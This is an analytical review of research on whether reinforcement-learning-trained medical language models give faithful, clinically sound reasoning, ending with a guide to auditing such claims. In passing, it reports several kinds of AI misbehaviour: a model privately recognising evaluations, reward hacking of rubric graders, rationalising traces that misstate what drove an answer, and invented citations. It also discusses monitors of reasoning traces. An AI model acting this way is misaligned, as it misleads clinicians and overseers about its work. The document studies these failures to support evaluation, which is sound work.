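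They also calculated an audit trail for each prediction, which estimates how much removing each feature would change the model's risk score. On 30 new notes, the estimates ranked the features almost exactly as actually removing them did (a correlation of 0.976). Many written traces fail a comparable test, because removing a stated reason often leaves the answer unchanged. They removed only one feature at a time, though, so the check could miss a cause when either of two features would be enough on its own.

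The audit trail looks mostly medically sensible. Palliative care and acute kidney failure raised the predicted risk, and walking independently lowered it. But one of the strongest features on the lower-risk side, which the filter had not removed, is labeled "discharge mentions". All the documents are discharge notes, so this feature looks more like a documentation habit than a fact about the patient.

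The surgeon shortcut would probably survive as well, because a feature for surgeons is neither a formatting mark nor a trace of removed personal details, and a language model could easily judge it relevant to a patient's risk. Mu and Chen acknowledge that clinicians should check the labels and that all their data came from one institution. They therefore have not shown that suppression makes predictions more reliable at other hospitals, which was a large part of why they tried it.

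### Information that the model does not use

A feature can be active and correctly labelled without affecting the answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the prompt "What is the color of grass?" activated two features that both appeared to represent green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. This second feature turned out to relate to the numerical codes for colours on web pages, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

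Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be the cause. A perfect ranking scores 0, and a random one averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it read only the passages that activated each feature most, the kind of evidence Gemini used to label features for Mu and Chen. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw which output words each feature promoted and which later features it influenced. Anthropic chose the groups to be confusing and asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, but they show that a convincing label is weak evidence of a feature's effect, and that researchers need to suppress the feature to find out whether it affects the answer.

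The same caution applies to probes. A probe might detect the unequal blood pressures in a model's activations even if the model diagnoses dissection entirely from the word "surgeon", because both are in the input.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that translates activations into prose. The method starts with two copies of a model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so in its output.

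Like rewarding a medical model for its final answer, this training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. A description could contain a false detail that doesn't harm the reconstruction, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

### A supplement to reading the trace

The two best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

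Part of Lindsey's reason is that written reasoning may become less informative as models improve, because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Goodfire's finding that larger models have their answers earlier is consistent with this.

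According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating activations into text is proving workable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such tools. It uses them alongside other safeguards because it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

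## What clinicians' ratings of the reasoning can show

Clinicians can judge a model's written reasoning without access to its weights, and their ratings are the most direct evidence for the "clinically consistent" half of the claim. Three recent studies compared such ratings, or automated versions of them, before and after reinforcement learning. The ratings were better after reinforcement learning in two studies and worse in one.

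### An infertility model that clinicians liked less after GRPO

In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small medical model on records from a Chinese hospital. Given a patient's age, hormone levels, ultrasound report and history, the model had to name the type of infertility, give an initial diagnosis, choose among 11 methods of assisted reproduction and 12 drug regimens for stimulating the ovaries, and set a starting dose. It also had to write out its reasoning.

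The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on records with worked reasoning. A language model wrote the reasoning, following six examples curated by two expert physicians. The second stage was GRPO, which rewarded every decision except the initial diagnosis and did not reward the reasoning.

Physicians with experience in reproductive medicine then rated both models' responses to 100 cases without knowing which model had written which. They scored the diagnosis, the reasoning and the feasibility of the treatment plan from 1 to 5, and assessed whether the reasoning contained irrelevant or invented material. Liu and colleagues do not say how many physicians took part.

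| Measure | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility, accuracy | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Method of assisted reproduction, accuracy | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Drug regimen, accuracy | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Starting dose, average error | 43.9 units | 44.9 units |
| Physicians' score for diagnosis | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Physicians' score for reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Physicians' score for feasibility | 4.21 | 4.09 |
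| Irrelevant or invented material | 18.6% | 15.0% |

The physicians also picked the best of three responses to each case. They chose the SFT model's response 51.2 percent of the time, the GRPO model's 26.2 percent and the treating doctor's original decision 22.7 percent.

The differences behind what Liu and colleagues call an alignment paradox are small. GRPO raised the average accuracy on the first three decisions from 76.7 to 77.1 percent, which could easily be due to chance with about 820 test cases, and only one of the four rewarded decisions improved. The scores for reasoning and feasibility fell by about a tenth of a point. A forced choice makes such a gap look larger because a response that seems only slightly better gets the whole vote. The study is still evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning makes reasoning more clinically consistent, since the physicians' scores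 did not rise on any of the three scales.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning drifted away from the experts' style because the reward did not depend on it. That is plausible, but the GRPO model did slightly worse on drug regimens and doses, which could explain why physicians found its plans less feasible. Its second-stage training data also contained an unusually large share of rare and confusing cases.

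The accuracy figures count a model as right when it agrees with the treating doctor's original decision, yet the physicians ranked those decisions low and preferred one of the models' responses more than three-quarters of the time. Either they often disagreed with the original decisions or they were swayed by how the models presented their answers. A developer who reports "clinical consistency" therefore has to say whether the model agrees with past decisions or satisfies the clinicians who read its output, since a model can do better on one standard and worse on the other.

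### Two studies that favour reinforcement learning

The clinicians in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* preferred the trained model's rationales to the base model's. They checked the rationales for 521 questions for errors in five areas, such as the differential diagnosis and the treatment plan, and judged their clarity and organisation. The trained model's rationales were clearer on 64 percent of the questions and better organised on 45 percent. They had fewer clinical errors on 49 percent and more on 22 percent.

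The training had rewarded these same qualities, using a reward model that applied the clinicians' rubric. The result shows that developers can train a model to write what clinicians value, but not that a reward for correct answers would have the same effect. The clinicians did not rate the version that the researchers trained with ordinary GRPO and an answer reward. The trained model they did rate had gone through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the ratings how much reinforcement learning contributed.

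Clinicians can rate reasoning as clearer and better organised even when it is less accurate. On questions that the base model got right and the trained model got wrong, the score for clinical accuracy and completeness fell by an average of 1.88 points, while clarity rose by 0.38 and organisation by 0.25. The clinicians had the correct answer in front of them, which must have made the errors easier to spot than they would be for a doctor on a ward, who wouldn't have it.

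In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied three small models that read a radiology report and listed which of 13 findings it mentioned, with a reason for each. They first fine-tuned the models on the correct lists without any reasoning, then applied GRPO with a reward based only on correct answers and format.

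They measured the reasoning in two ways:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true findings that the reasoning mentions}}{\text{all true findings}} \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{\text{predicted findings with an explicit reason}}{\text{all predicted findings}}$$

GPT-4o did the scoring. Both measures improved in eight of the nine comparisons, which covered three models on three sets of reports. A second scoring with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash led to the same conclusion, although Gemini sometimes gave credit for just mentioning a disease.

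Recall also partly measures accuracy. A model that lists more of the true findings and writes a sentence about each will score higher on recall even if the sentences are no better. Comprehensiveness is more informative, but an explicit reason can still be wrong. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly checked for mentions of particular diseases, and that future work should check whether the reasoning is based on evidence in the report.

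Two radiologists, both co-authors of the paper, also compared the reasoning from before and after GRPO on 50 reports, with the order shuffled. One preferred the GRPO version 30 times and the earlier version 17 times, with 3 ties. The other preferred the GRPO version 18 times and the earlier version 11 times, with 21 ties. Both favored the GRPO version overall, but each radiologist's split could be due to chance.

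The first stage of training explains much of the contrast with the infertility study. Supervised fine-tuning on bare lists had damaged the models' reasoning, and one of the three, a Llama model, had stopped giving explanations altogether. GRPO restored some of that reasoning because it rewarded only responses with extractable reasoning. In the infertility study, the first stage had taught the model to write like the experts, which GRPO could then weaken. Wei and colleagues also tried a second round of supervised fine-tuning on just 200 reports with worked reasoning, which produced better reasoning than GRPO but usually slightly less accurate lists.

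### Expert judgement and lay trust

Patients read medical explanations too, and usually can't check them. Besides their tests with hints and deleted findings, Afolabi and colleagues had ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 questions from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people ask doctors medical questions. Five physicians rated all 90 answers for logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. Ten lay people rated them for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether the advice gave clear steps to take.

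The physicians' average score for completeness was 4.19 out of 5 for ChatGPT, 3.24 for Claude and 2.98 for Gemini. But the lay raters trusted all three about equally, with averages of 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83.

Within each model's 30 answers, lay people's trust correlated with physicians' accuracy scores at 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate (a correlation of −0.37).

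These correlations need careful reading, because the raters within each group agreed only moderately. The reliability of the average score was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Noise in both sets of scores weakens any correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{0.49 \times 0.50} \approx 0.49\, r_{\text{true}}$$

Even if lay trust tracked medical accuracy perfectly, the observed correlation would be only about 0.5. Gemini's correlation of 0.47 is therefore close to the maximum, while those for Claude and ChatGPT suggest little relationship. But with 30 answers per model, even the gap between 0.47 and 0.03 could be chance. The safest conclusion is that lay trust is an unreliable guide to medical quality.

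Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' scores as measures of faithfulness, but none of the five criteria concerns how the model produced its answer. The physicians read a patient's question and a short reply, and from these they could judge only whether the reply was medically sound.

### Why ratings cannot establish faithfulness

Two models could write exactly the same trace about the man with chest pain, even if one diagnosed aortic dissection from his unequal blood pressures, the reason given in the trace, and the other from the word "surgeon". A rater would have no basis for scoring the two traces differently. More raters, more experienced raters or a better scoring guide wouldn't help, because the models differ only in what caused the text.

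For example, Gemini wrote the reasoning for ChexReason's training when it already had the labels. The radiologists' review helped make that reasoning medically sound, but it was still a rationalisation of those labels.

Clinicians who rate a trace can notice when it contradicts the model's answer. But training that makes traces more coherent removes the contradictions they could have caught, whether or not the traces become more faithful. The psychiatric researchers accept this limit, writing that rationales are "observable outputs rather than direct measurements of internal computation", and they call for tests that alter the input.

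Within that limit, ratings are valuable because clinicians can establish whether the steps in a trace are true, whether the trace covers the important alternatives and whether a colleague could follow it. Ablations and probes don't measure any of these.

### When a good argument is enough

A developer could reply that the origin of an argument doesn't matter. We accept a mathematical proof because each step follows, whether its author found it by insight or by luck. Likewise, a doctor who has checked a model's argument has a good reason to act on it, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

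This reply works well for some tasks. In an example from Wei and colleagues' prompt, the reasoning lists "support devices" as a finding because the report mentions an endotracheal tube and two other lines. A reader can confirm this from the report in seconds, without knowing what happened inside the model.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models use software tools, summarises earlier research on people who work with AI. That research found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI advice, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A doctor who would have to work through the whole case again to check an argument may simply accept it.

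The reply is weaker when the argument rests on the model's own observations. "There is consolidation in the left lower lobe, so this is pneumonia" is a valid argument if the consolidation is there. A radiologist can look at the scan, but a family doctor who relies on the model to read it cannot check the premise independently. Medical image models often describe things they did not get from the image.

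It also fails when every statement is true but the selection is misleading. Unlike proofs, most diagnostic arguments support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so one more fact can overturn them. If a hint led a model to answer heart attack, its reasoning can still truthfully cite the patient's age, chest pain and high blood pressure. To see what is wrong, the doctor has to go back to the patient's record, weigh the alternatives and notice the omitted difference between the patient's two arms. In Wei and colleagues' task, too, checking the listed findings is quick, but discovering a missed one requires reading the whole report.

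Above all, a hospital can't tell from a sound argument about one patient how the model will behave with the next. To decide whether to deploy the model, or find out where it will fail or whether it treats some patients unfairly, the hospital needs to know what drives its answers.

### Whether explanations lead clinicians to accept wrong advice

The reply also assumes that clinicians check the argument, but they often follow wrong advice even without a persuasive explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones.

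In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning makes radiologists' diagnoses more or less accurate. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases, with scans. One group worked alone. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

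Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Part of the 7.2-point difference may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it didn't. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this, but had no significant advantage in one limited to cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format.

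The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the ranked list, this means the diagnosis in first place.

| What the radiologist saw | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90% | 81% | 25% | 31% |
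| Ranked list of five | 88% | 75% | 63% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% | 94% | no such cases | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30 percent) as with the plain diagnosis (25 to 31 percent), so the reasoning neither noticeably misled them nor helped them reject bad advice.

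The radiologists also didn't seem to depend much on the reasoning being sound. They followed correct diagnoses 94 percent of the time when the step-by-step explanation contained errors and 91 percent when it did not. These were different cases, so some of the faulty explanations may have accompanied easier diagnoses. But if the radiologists had used the steps to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, we would expect errors in the steps to make them less likely to follow it.

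*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw a model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

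A wrong answer from the model could mislead physicians who were right at first. In these cases, 23 of 25 physicians' answers (92 percent) stayed right when the physician thought that none of the passages supported the model, but only 8 of 23 (35 percent) did when at least one passage seemed supportive. Chanda and colleagues point out that no passage could have supported a wrong answer. Some passages were probably about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to answer the question.

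These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which passages seemed supportive. A physician who was already unsure may have read the passages more generously and been readier to switch, in which case the passages did not cause the error. The physicians also saw quoted sources instead of a reasoning trace, though both serve to give the reader grounds for the answer.

Neither experiment compared advice from a model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning. That comparison is worth making because training in the psychiatric study made rationales clearer and better organised even where it had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. To find out whether those rationales would also persuade more doctors, researchers would have to show them to doctors who don't have the answer key and count how many change a correct diagnosis.

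## Training that rewards the reasoning as well as the answer

If a reward for correct answers doesn't constrain the reasoning, developers can reward the reasoning too. Several medical teams have tried this since late 2025, and most describe the resulting reasoning as faithful. They usually mean that it is medically accurate or supported by its sources, but neither guarantees that it reflects what produced the answer.

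### Rewarding structure and cross-references

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, trained a small Qwen model on medical exam questions with a variant of GRPO. They wanted its reasoning to be accurate, faithful and comprehensive, and used this reward:

$$r = 10\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

The accuracy term is 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise. The reasoning term is 1 if the response puts its analysis and conclusion in separate tags and splits the analysis into an intuitive and an analytical part. It rises to 1.5 if the conclusion also refers back to the analysis. The consistency term discourages irrelevant text, such as words in another language. No term checks whether a medical statement is true.

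The points for structure matter more than their small weight suggests, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group. Suppose two of five responses earn the half point for a cross-reference. If all five have the right answer and otherwise score the same, those two get an advantage of +1.22 and the other three get −0.82, the same as if the cross-reference were worth ten points. If three answers are right and two are wrong, the half point changes a response's advantage by only about 0.1. The model therefore learns structure mainly from questions that it always gets right or always gets wrong.

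Gu and colleagues had language models count features of the reasoning. Their faithfulness score is the number of distinct, relevant and correct medical claims it contains. The table shows the results on MedQA, where "imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct claims | Invented or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 6.38 | 0.69 |
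| Ordinary GRPO | 50% | 6.85 | 1.21 |
| Clinical reward | 52% | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Imitation, then ordinary GRPO | 51% | 11.09 | 0.81 |
| Imitation, then clinical reward | 53% | 12.95 | 0.76 |

Longer responses tend to contain more correct claims, and ordinary GRPO shortened the responses more than the clinical reward did, so part of the clinical reward's advantage in correct claims may come from length. All four trained versions also invented more claims than the untrained model, on this benchmark and on two others. But the final model invented about 6 claims per 100 correct ones, compared with 11 before training. Most of that improvement seems to come from the imitation stage, because the clinical reward alone left the ratio at 11.

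### Rewarding a match with a graph of the evidence

In *MedCEG*, Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) rewarded the content of the reasoning. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain thousands of difficult cases and kept the explanations that reached the right answer. Other language models broke each explanation into short statements, such as "unequal blood pressures suggest aortic dissection", and linked them into a graph. Mu and colleagues then worked backwards from the answer and kept only the statements that led to it. If A led to B and B led to C, they also removed any direct link from A to C, so that every step was explicit.

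During training, a language model turned each new reasoning trace into a graph of the same kind, and the reward compared the two:

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = 0.5\,R_{\text{node}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{struct}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{chain}}$$

$R_{\text{node}}$ measures how well the trace covers the concepts in the reference graph. $R_{\text{struct}}$ is the share of reference statements that appear in the trace, and $R_{\text{chain}}$ is the share that appear there in one connected group. The reasoning score made up 30 percent of the total reward, the answer 60 percent and the format 10 percent.

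Suppose the reference graph for the chest-pain case has four statements: high blood pressure predisposes to dissection, unequal arm pressures suggest dissection, the X-ray shows a widened mediastinum, and a widened mediastinum suggests dissection. A trace that mentions every concept but omits the last statement scores 1 for concepts and 3/4 for statements. It scores only 2/4 for connection because nothing links the X-ray to the diagnosis. Its reasoning score is 0.825, and its total reward is about 0.95 if the answer is right. A trace with all four statements earns 1, even if the model chose dissection because of the word "surgeon" and then wrote the statements, since the reward measures only resemblance to Gemini's explanation.

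The reasoning reward improved accuracy. On the three main benchmarks, the average rose from 41.0 percent for the original Llama model to 53.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 56.9 after reinforcement learning. (Mu and colleagues report 58.6 for the last figure, but the three scores they list average 56.9.) Without the reasoning reward, reinforcement learning raised accuracy only slightly.

Language models also graded the reasoning behind 2,000 correct answers from each of several medical models. MedCEG scored 8.64 out of 10, and the best competing model scored 7.89. The grading guide defines "evidence faithfulness" as sticking to the facts of the case, and "interpretability" as being easy for a clinical colleague to follow. Both criteria apply to the written reasoning, so neither measures whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. MedCEG was also compared only with other teams'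 models, so the scores don't show how much reinforcement learning improved its reasoning.

One of the graded examples shows how such criteria can conflict with faithfulness. A competing model, trained only on answer rewards, summarised the patient's symptoms and then named a rare skin condition in its third step, before mentioning the biopsy or comparing the options. A human expert gave the reasoning zero for logical coherence because it assumed its conclusion from the start. It deserved a low mark as an argument, but if the model had settled on the diagnosis early, as Goodfire found models often do on recall questions, stating it early was the more faithful account. A reward for coherence could teach the model to state its diagnosis last without changing when it settles on one.

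### Withholding credit for unsupported claims

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a model that searches guidelines, drug information and research abstracts before it answers. It then writes a summary of the evidence in which every claim should cite a retrieved passage. After supervised fine-tuning, they first rewarded the model only for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 69.6 to 74.6 percent, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percent.

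In one case, this model correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. It also wrote that a trial, which it had never retrieved, showed that drugs in empagliflozin's class cut major cardiovascular events by 38 percent. The trial found a 14 percent reduction in those events and a 38 percent reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A reward based only on the final answer gives this response full marks despite the error.

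To prevent this, Chen and colleagues made the credit for a correct answer conditional on support for the claims:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

A small language model estimates the probability that each claim follows from its cited passage. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is their average score. Otherwise, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5 and the answer receives no credit. The other two terms reward relevant searches and penalise unnecessary ones.

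Suppose a model makes three relevant searches out of a maximum of eight, and its claims score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The reward is about 1.60 if the answer is right and 0.60 if it is wrong. If the last claim scores 0.6 instead, the reward is −0.09 even when the answer is right. A well-supported wrong answer therefore gets a higher reward than a right answer with one unsupported claim.

With this reward, unsupported claims fell to 4.7 percent and accuracy was 75.1 percent. Two physicians checked 300 citations and found unsupported-claim rates of 29.9 percent for the answer-only model and 5.2 percent for the full model, close to the automated figures. This agreement is surprising because Chen and colleagues deliberately included extra unsupported claims in the sample, which should have raised both rates.

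They also varied the weight on $r_{\text{faith}}$. The evidence score in the table measures overlap with claims that physicians wrote for the same questions, and falls if the model omits any of them or adds others. Reliability is the average of five ratings by GPT-5.5, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Weight on faithfulness | Accuracy | Evidence score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.56% | 58.7 | 3.65 |
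| 0.1 | 74.70% | 65.3 | 3.92 |
| 0.2 | 74.85% | 72.4 | 4.12 |
| 0.5 | 75.12% | 82.6 | 4.38 |
| 0.8 | 74.68% | 85.5 | 4.28 |
| 1.0 | 74.05% | 86.2 | 4.15 |

When the weight increases from 0 to 0.5, the evidence score rises by 24 points and accuracy by about half a point. Accuracy varied by about 0.4 points between repeat runs, so the results suggest that better evidence didn't reduce accuracy, but they don't show that it improved it.

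Besides having a different weight from the other rows, the first row has the condition on answer credit switched off. It probably lacks the search rewards too, since a separate run that removed only the two faithfulness terms scored 74.80 for accuracy and 61.3 for evidence. Compared with that run, accuracy doesn't rise at a weight of 0.1.

Above a weight of 0.5, the evidence score keeps rising while accuracy and reliability fall, and Chen and colleagues report that the answers start to hedge. The formula may explain this, because a right answer is always worth 1, while an extra 0.1 of average support is worth 0.05 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.1 at a weight of 1.0. A vague claim such as "some patients benefit from this drug" is easier to support than a definite recommendation, but less useful to a doctor choosing a treatment. Choosing the weight by the evidence score alone would have led to 1.0,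 where accuracy and reliability are lower than at 0.5.

### Faithful to the sources or to the process

Faithfulness to sources is valuable because a doctor can check the summary's claims against the cited passages. But a model could diagnose aortic dissection because of the word "surgeon", then search for guidelines on the condition and cite them accurately. Every claim would pass Chen and colleagues' check, but the summary would still misrepresent how the model reached the diagnosis.

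A grader that only reads text can't detect whether the stated reasoning produced the answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "faithfulness bias" for reward models' tendency to score plausible explanations above faithful ones, and attributes it to the models' lack of access to what caused an answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They distinguish whether reasoning is grounded in evidence from whether that evidence influenced the decision, and write that "our method can only enforce the former".

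They did, however, test whether the evidence influenced the answers, which the Clinical-R1 and MedCEG teams did not. They replaced the retrieved passages with passages retrieved for other questions. They report that accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the full model and only 5.2 for the answer-only model, which suggests that the answer-only model had mostly answered from memory.

The size of these drops is uncertain. The test used 800 questions, but the accuracies given for the normal condition are identical to the full-benchmark averages, so each drop seems to compare two different sets of questions. The scores with swapped passages are comparable because both models answered the same 800 questions. The full model scored 58.5 percent and the answer-only model 69.4, a gap too large to be due to chance.

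This is good evidence that the full reward made retrieved text matter more to the answer. It doesn't show that the specific claims in the summary mattered, because the swap replaced everything the model had retrieved. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from sensible caution, because the prompt told the model to say when evidence was insufficient. In practice, a model that relies on its sources also does worse when the search returns the wrong ones.

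Researchers can also reward faithfulness directly. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a trace if a second model, after reading it, correctly predicts how the first would answer an altered question. In the chest-pain case, a trace that showed the answer relied on the word "surgeon" would help the second model predict that changing the word to "cardiologist" would change the answer, while a trace that cited only the patient's findings would mislead it.

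Training this way improved the detection of planted cues by 35 percentage points, but it improved predictions about more general changes to the question by only 2 points. It didn't help with cues against an answer rather than for one. The models therefore learned to disclose a particular kind of influence, which is useful but narrower than general faithfulness.

### Whether gains carry over to other measures

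Models trained by different methods can be similarly accurate but score differently on faithfulness. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The comparison used school mathematics problems and Qwen models of four sizes. At the largest size, the two methods had similar accuracy (75.5 percent for GRPO and 74.0 percent for DPO), but GRPO scored higher on two measures of faithfulness: entailment (0.491 against 0.314) and ratings by a language-model judge (0.748 against 0.576).

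Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that GRPO's reasoning tends to reflect the model's internal decision process more faithfully, but neither measure tests this. The entailment score measures whether the model's reasoning implies a reference explanation, and the judge rated coherence and correctness. The entailment score for GRPO was also almost the same in the smallest model (0.476), which solved only a quarter of the problems. Because the score hardly changes while accuracy triples, it may reflect the style of the solutions more than their substance.

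The results also depended on model size. The 3-billion-parameter model solved only 5.5 percent of the problems after GRPO, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to unsuitable training settings. They didn't report scores for the models before training, so we can't tell whether either method improved the reasoning.

Even measures that test the reasoning process can give conflicting results. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do well on one faithfulness test at a time, then tested them on the others. They sampled several traces for each question, scored them for faithfulness, and trained the model either to imitate the most faithful trace or to prefer it to the least faithful one. They didn't use GRPO because the tests take too long to run during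 training.

Four of the tests alter the trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with filler, or rewording part of it. The answer should become less likely after the first three changes and stay the same after the last. Training on one of these tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. If the scores had moved at random, about 36 would have improved on each dataset.

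Training a model to respond to inserted mistakes worsened its result on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases. In one Llama model, the score for responding to mistakes rose from 0.097 to 0.191, but the effect of harmless rewording also grew, from 0.022 to 0.038. A model can apparently learn to react more to any change in its trace, including changes that shouldn't matter.

Another test alters the model instead of the text. Researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step and check whether its answer changes. Training on this test improved scores on the text-altering tests in 47 of 55 comparisons, so Sun and colleagues consider it the more reliable training target. But the average gains across all measures were only 0.013 to 0.020, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. Sun and colleagues also stress that nobody has a definitive measure of faithfulness to check the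 others against, so a developer who reports a gain on one test should claim only an improvement on that test.

### Why a rewarded measure loses value as evidence

A score is useful evidence when high scores usually come from the property we care about. Training can break that connection. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple model of how this happens when another language model does the grading:

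$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias is whatever raises the grader's score without making the response better, such as length or flattery. If quality and bias vary independently, the covariance term in the Price equation implies that a small update raises each in proportion to its variance across responses. If quality has a variance of 4 and bias a variance of 1, four-fifths of the early rise in score is real improvement. Once the responses are almost equally good and the variance of quality has fallen to 0.25, with the variance of bias still at 1, only a fifth of any further rise is real.

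*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical example in which a panel of three leading models compared responses from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the prompts when judging by the training rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when judging without it. The grader used in training had applied the rubric well, but the rubric left out qualities such as relevance, concision and factual precision.

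The same doubt applies to *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded a medical model's steps according to a rubric that clinicians helped design. The rubric covers five areas, from asking a clear question to reviewing the final decision. Zhang and colleagues present higher scores in these areas as evidence of more faithful reasoning. When they left one area out of the reward for their smaller model, that area lost between about a third and nine-tenths of its improvement. Some of the improvement therefore occurred without a direct reward, but much of it depended on one. They acknowledge that models "may learn to satisfy rubric criteria without fully eliminating unsupported claims".

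A measure that plays no part in training can show whether the improvement is real. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the same responses every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the stronger judge is only stricter, the gap between the two scores stays constant. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls, the model is learning to satisfy the training judge at the expense of quality.

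Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution by using one model for the reward and GPT-5.5 for the evaluation. This guards against quirks of the reward model, but the reward and the evaluation both check whether a passage supports a claim, so a trained model that decides on its answer first and finds citations afterwards can score well on both. Their test with swapped passages is more informative about the reasoning process because it measures something the reward did not include.

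## How to audit a claim of interpretable reasoning

Anyone assessing a developer's claim, for example for a hospital that may buy the model, should first ask which property the developer means. "More interpretable and clinically consistent" could mean at least seven different things. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each one. To claim that training improved a property, the developer also needs the same measurement from before training.

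| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate | Scores on unseen cases, with an interval | Scores from the grader used in training |
| Its reasoning is medically correct | Blind ratings by clinicians who check each step against the case | Correct final answers |
| It agrees with clinicians or guidelines | Agreement with a named group or guideline, beyond what chance would give | Agreement with the benchmark's answer key |
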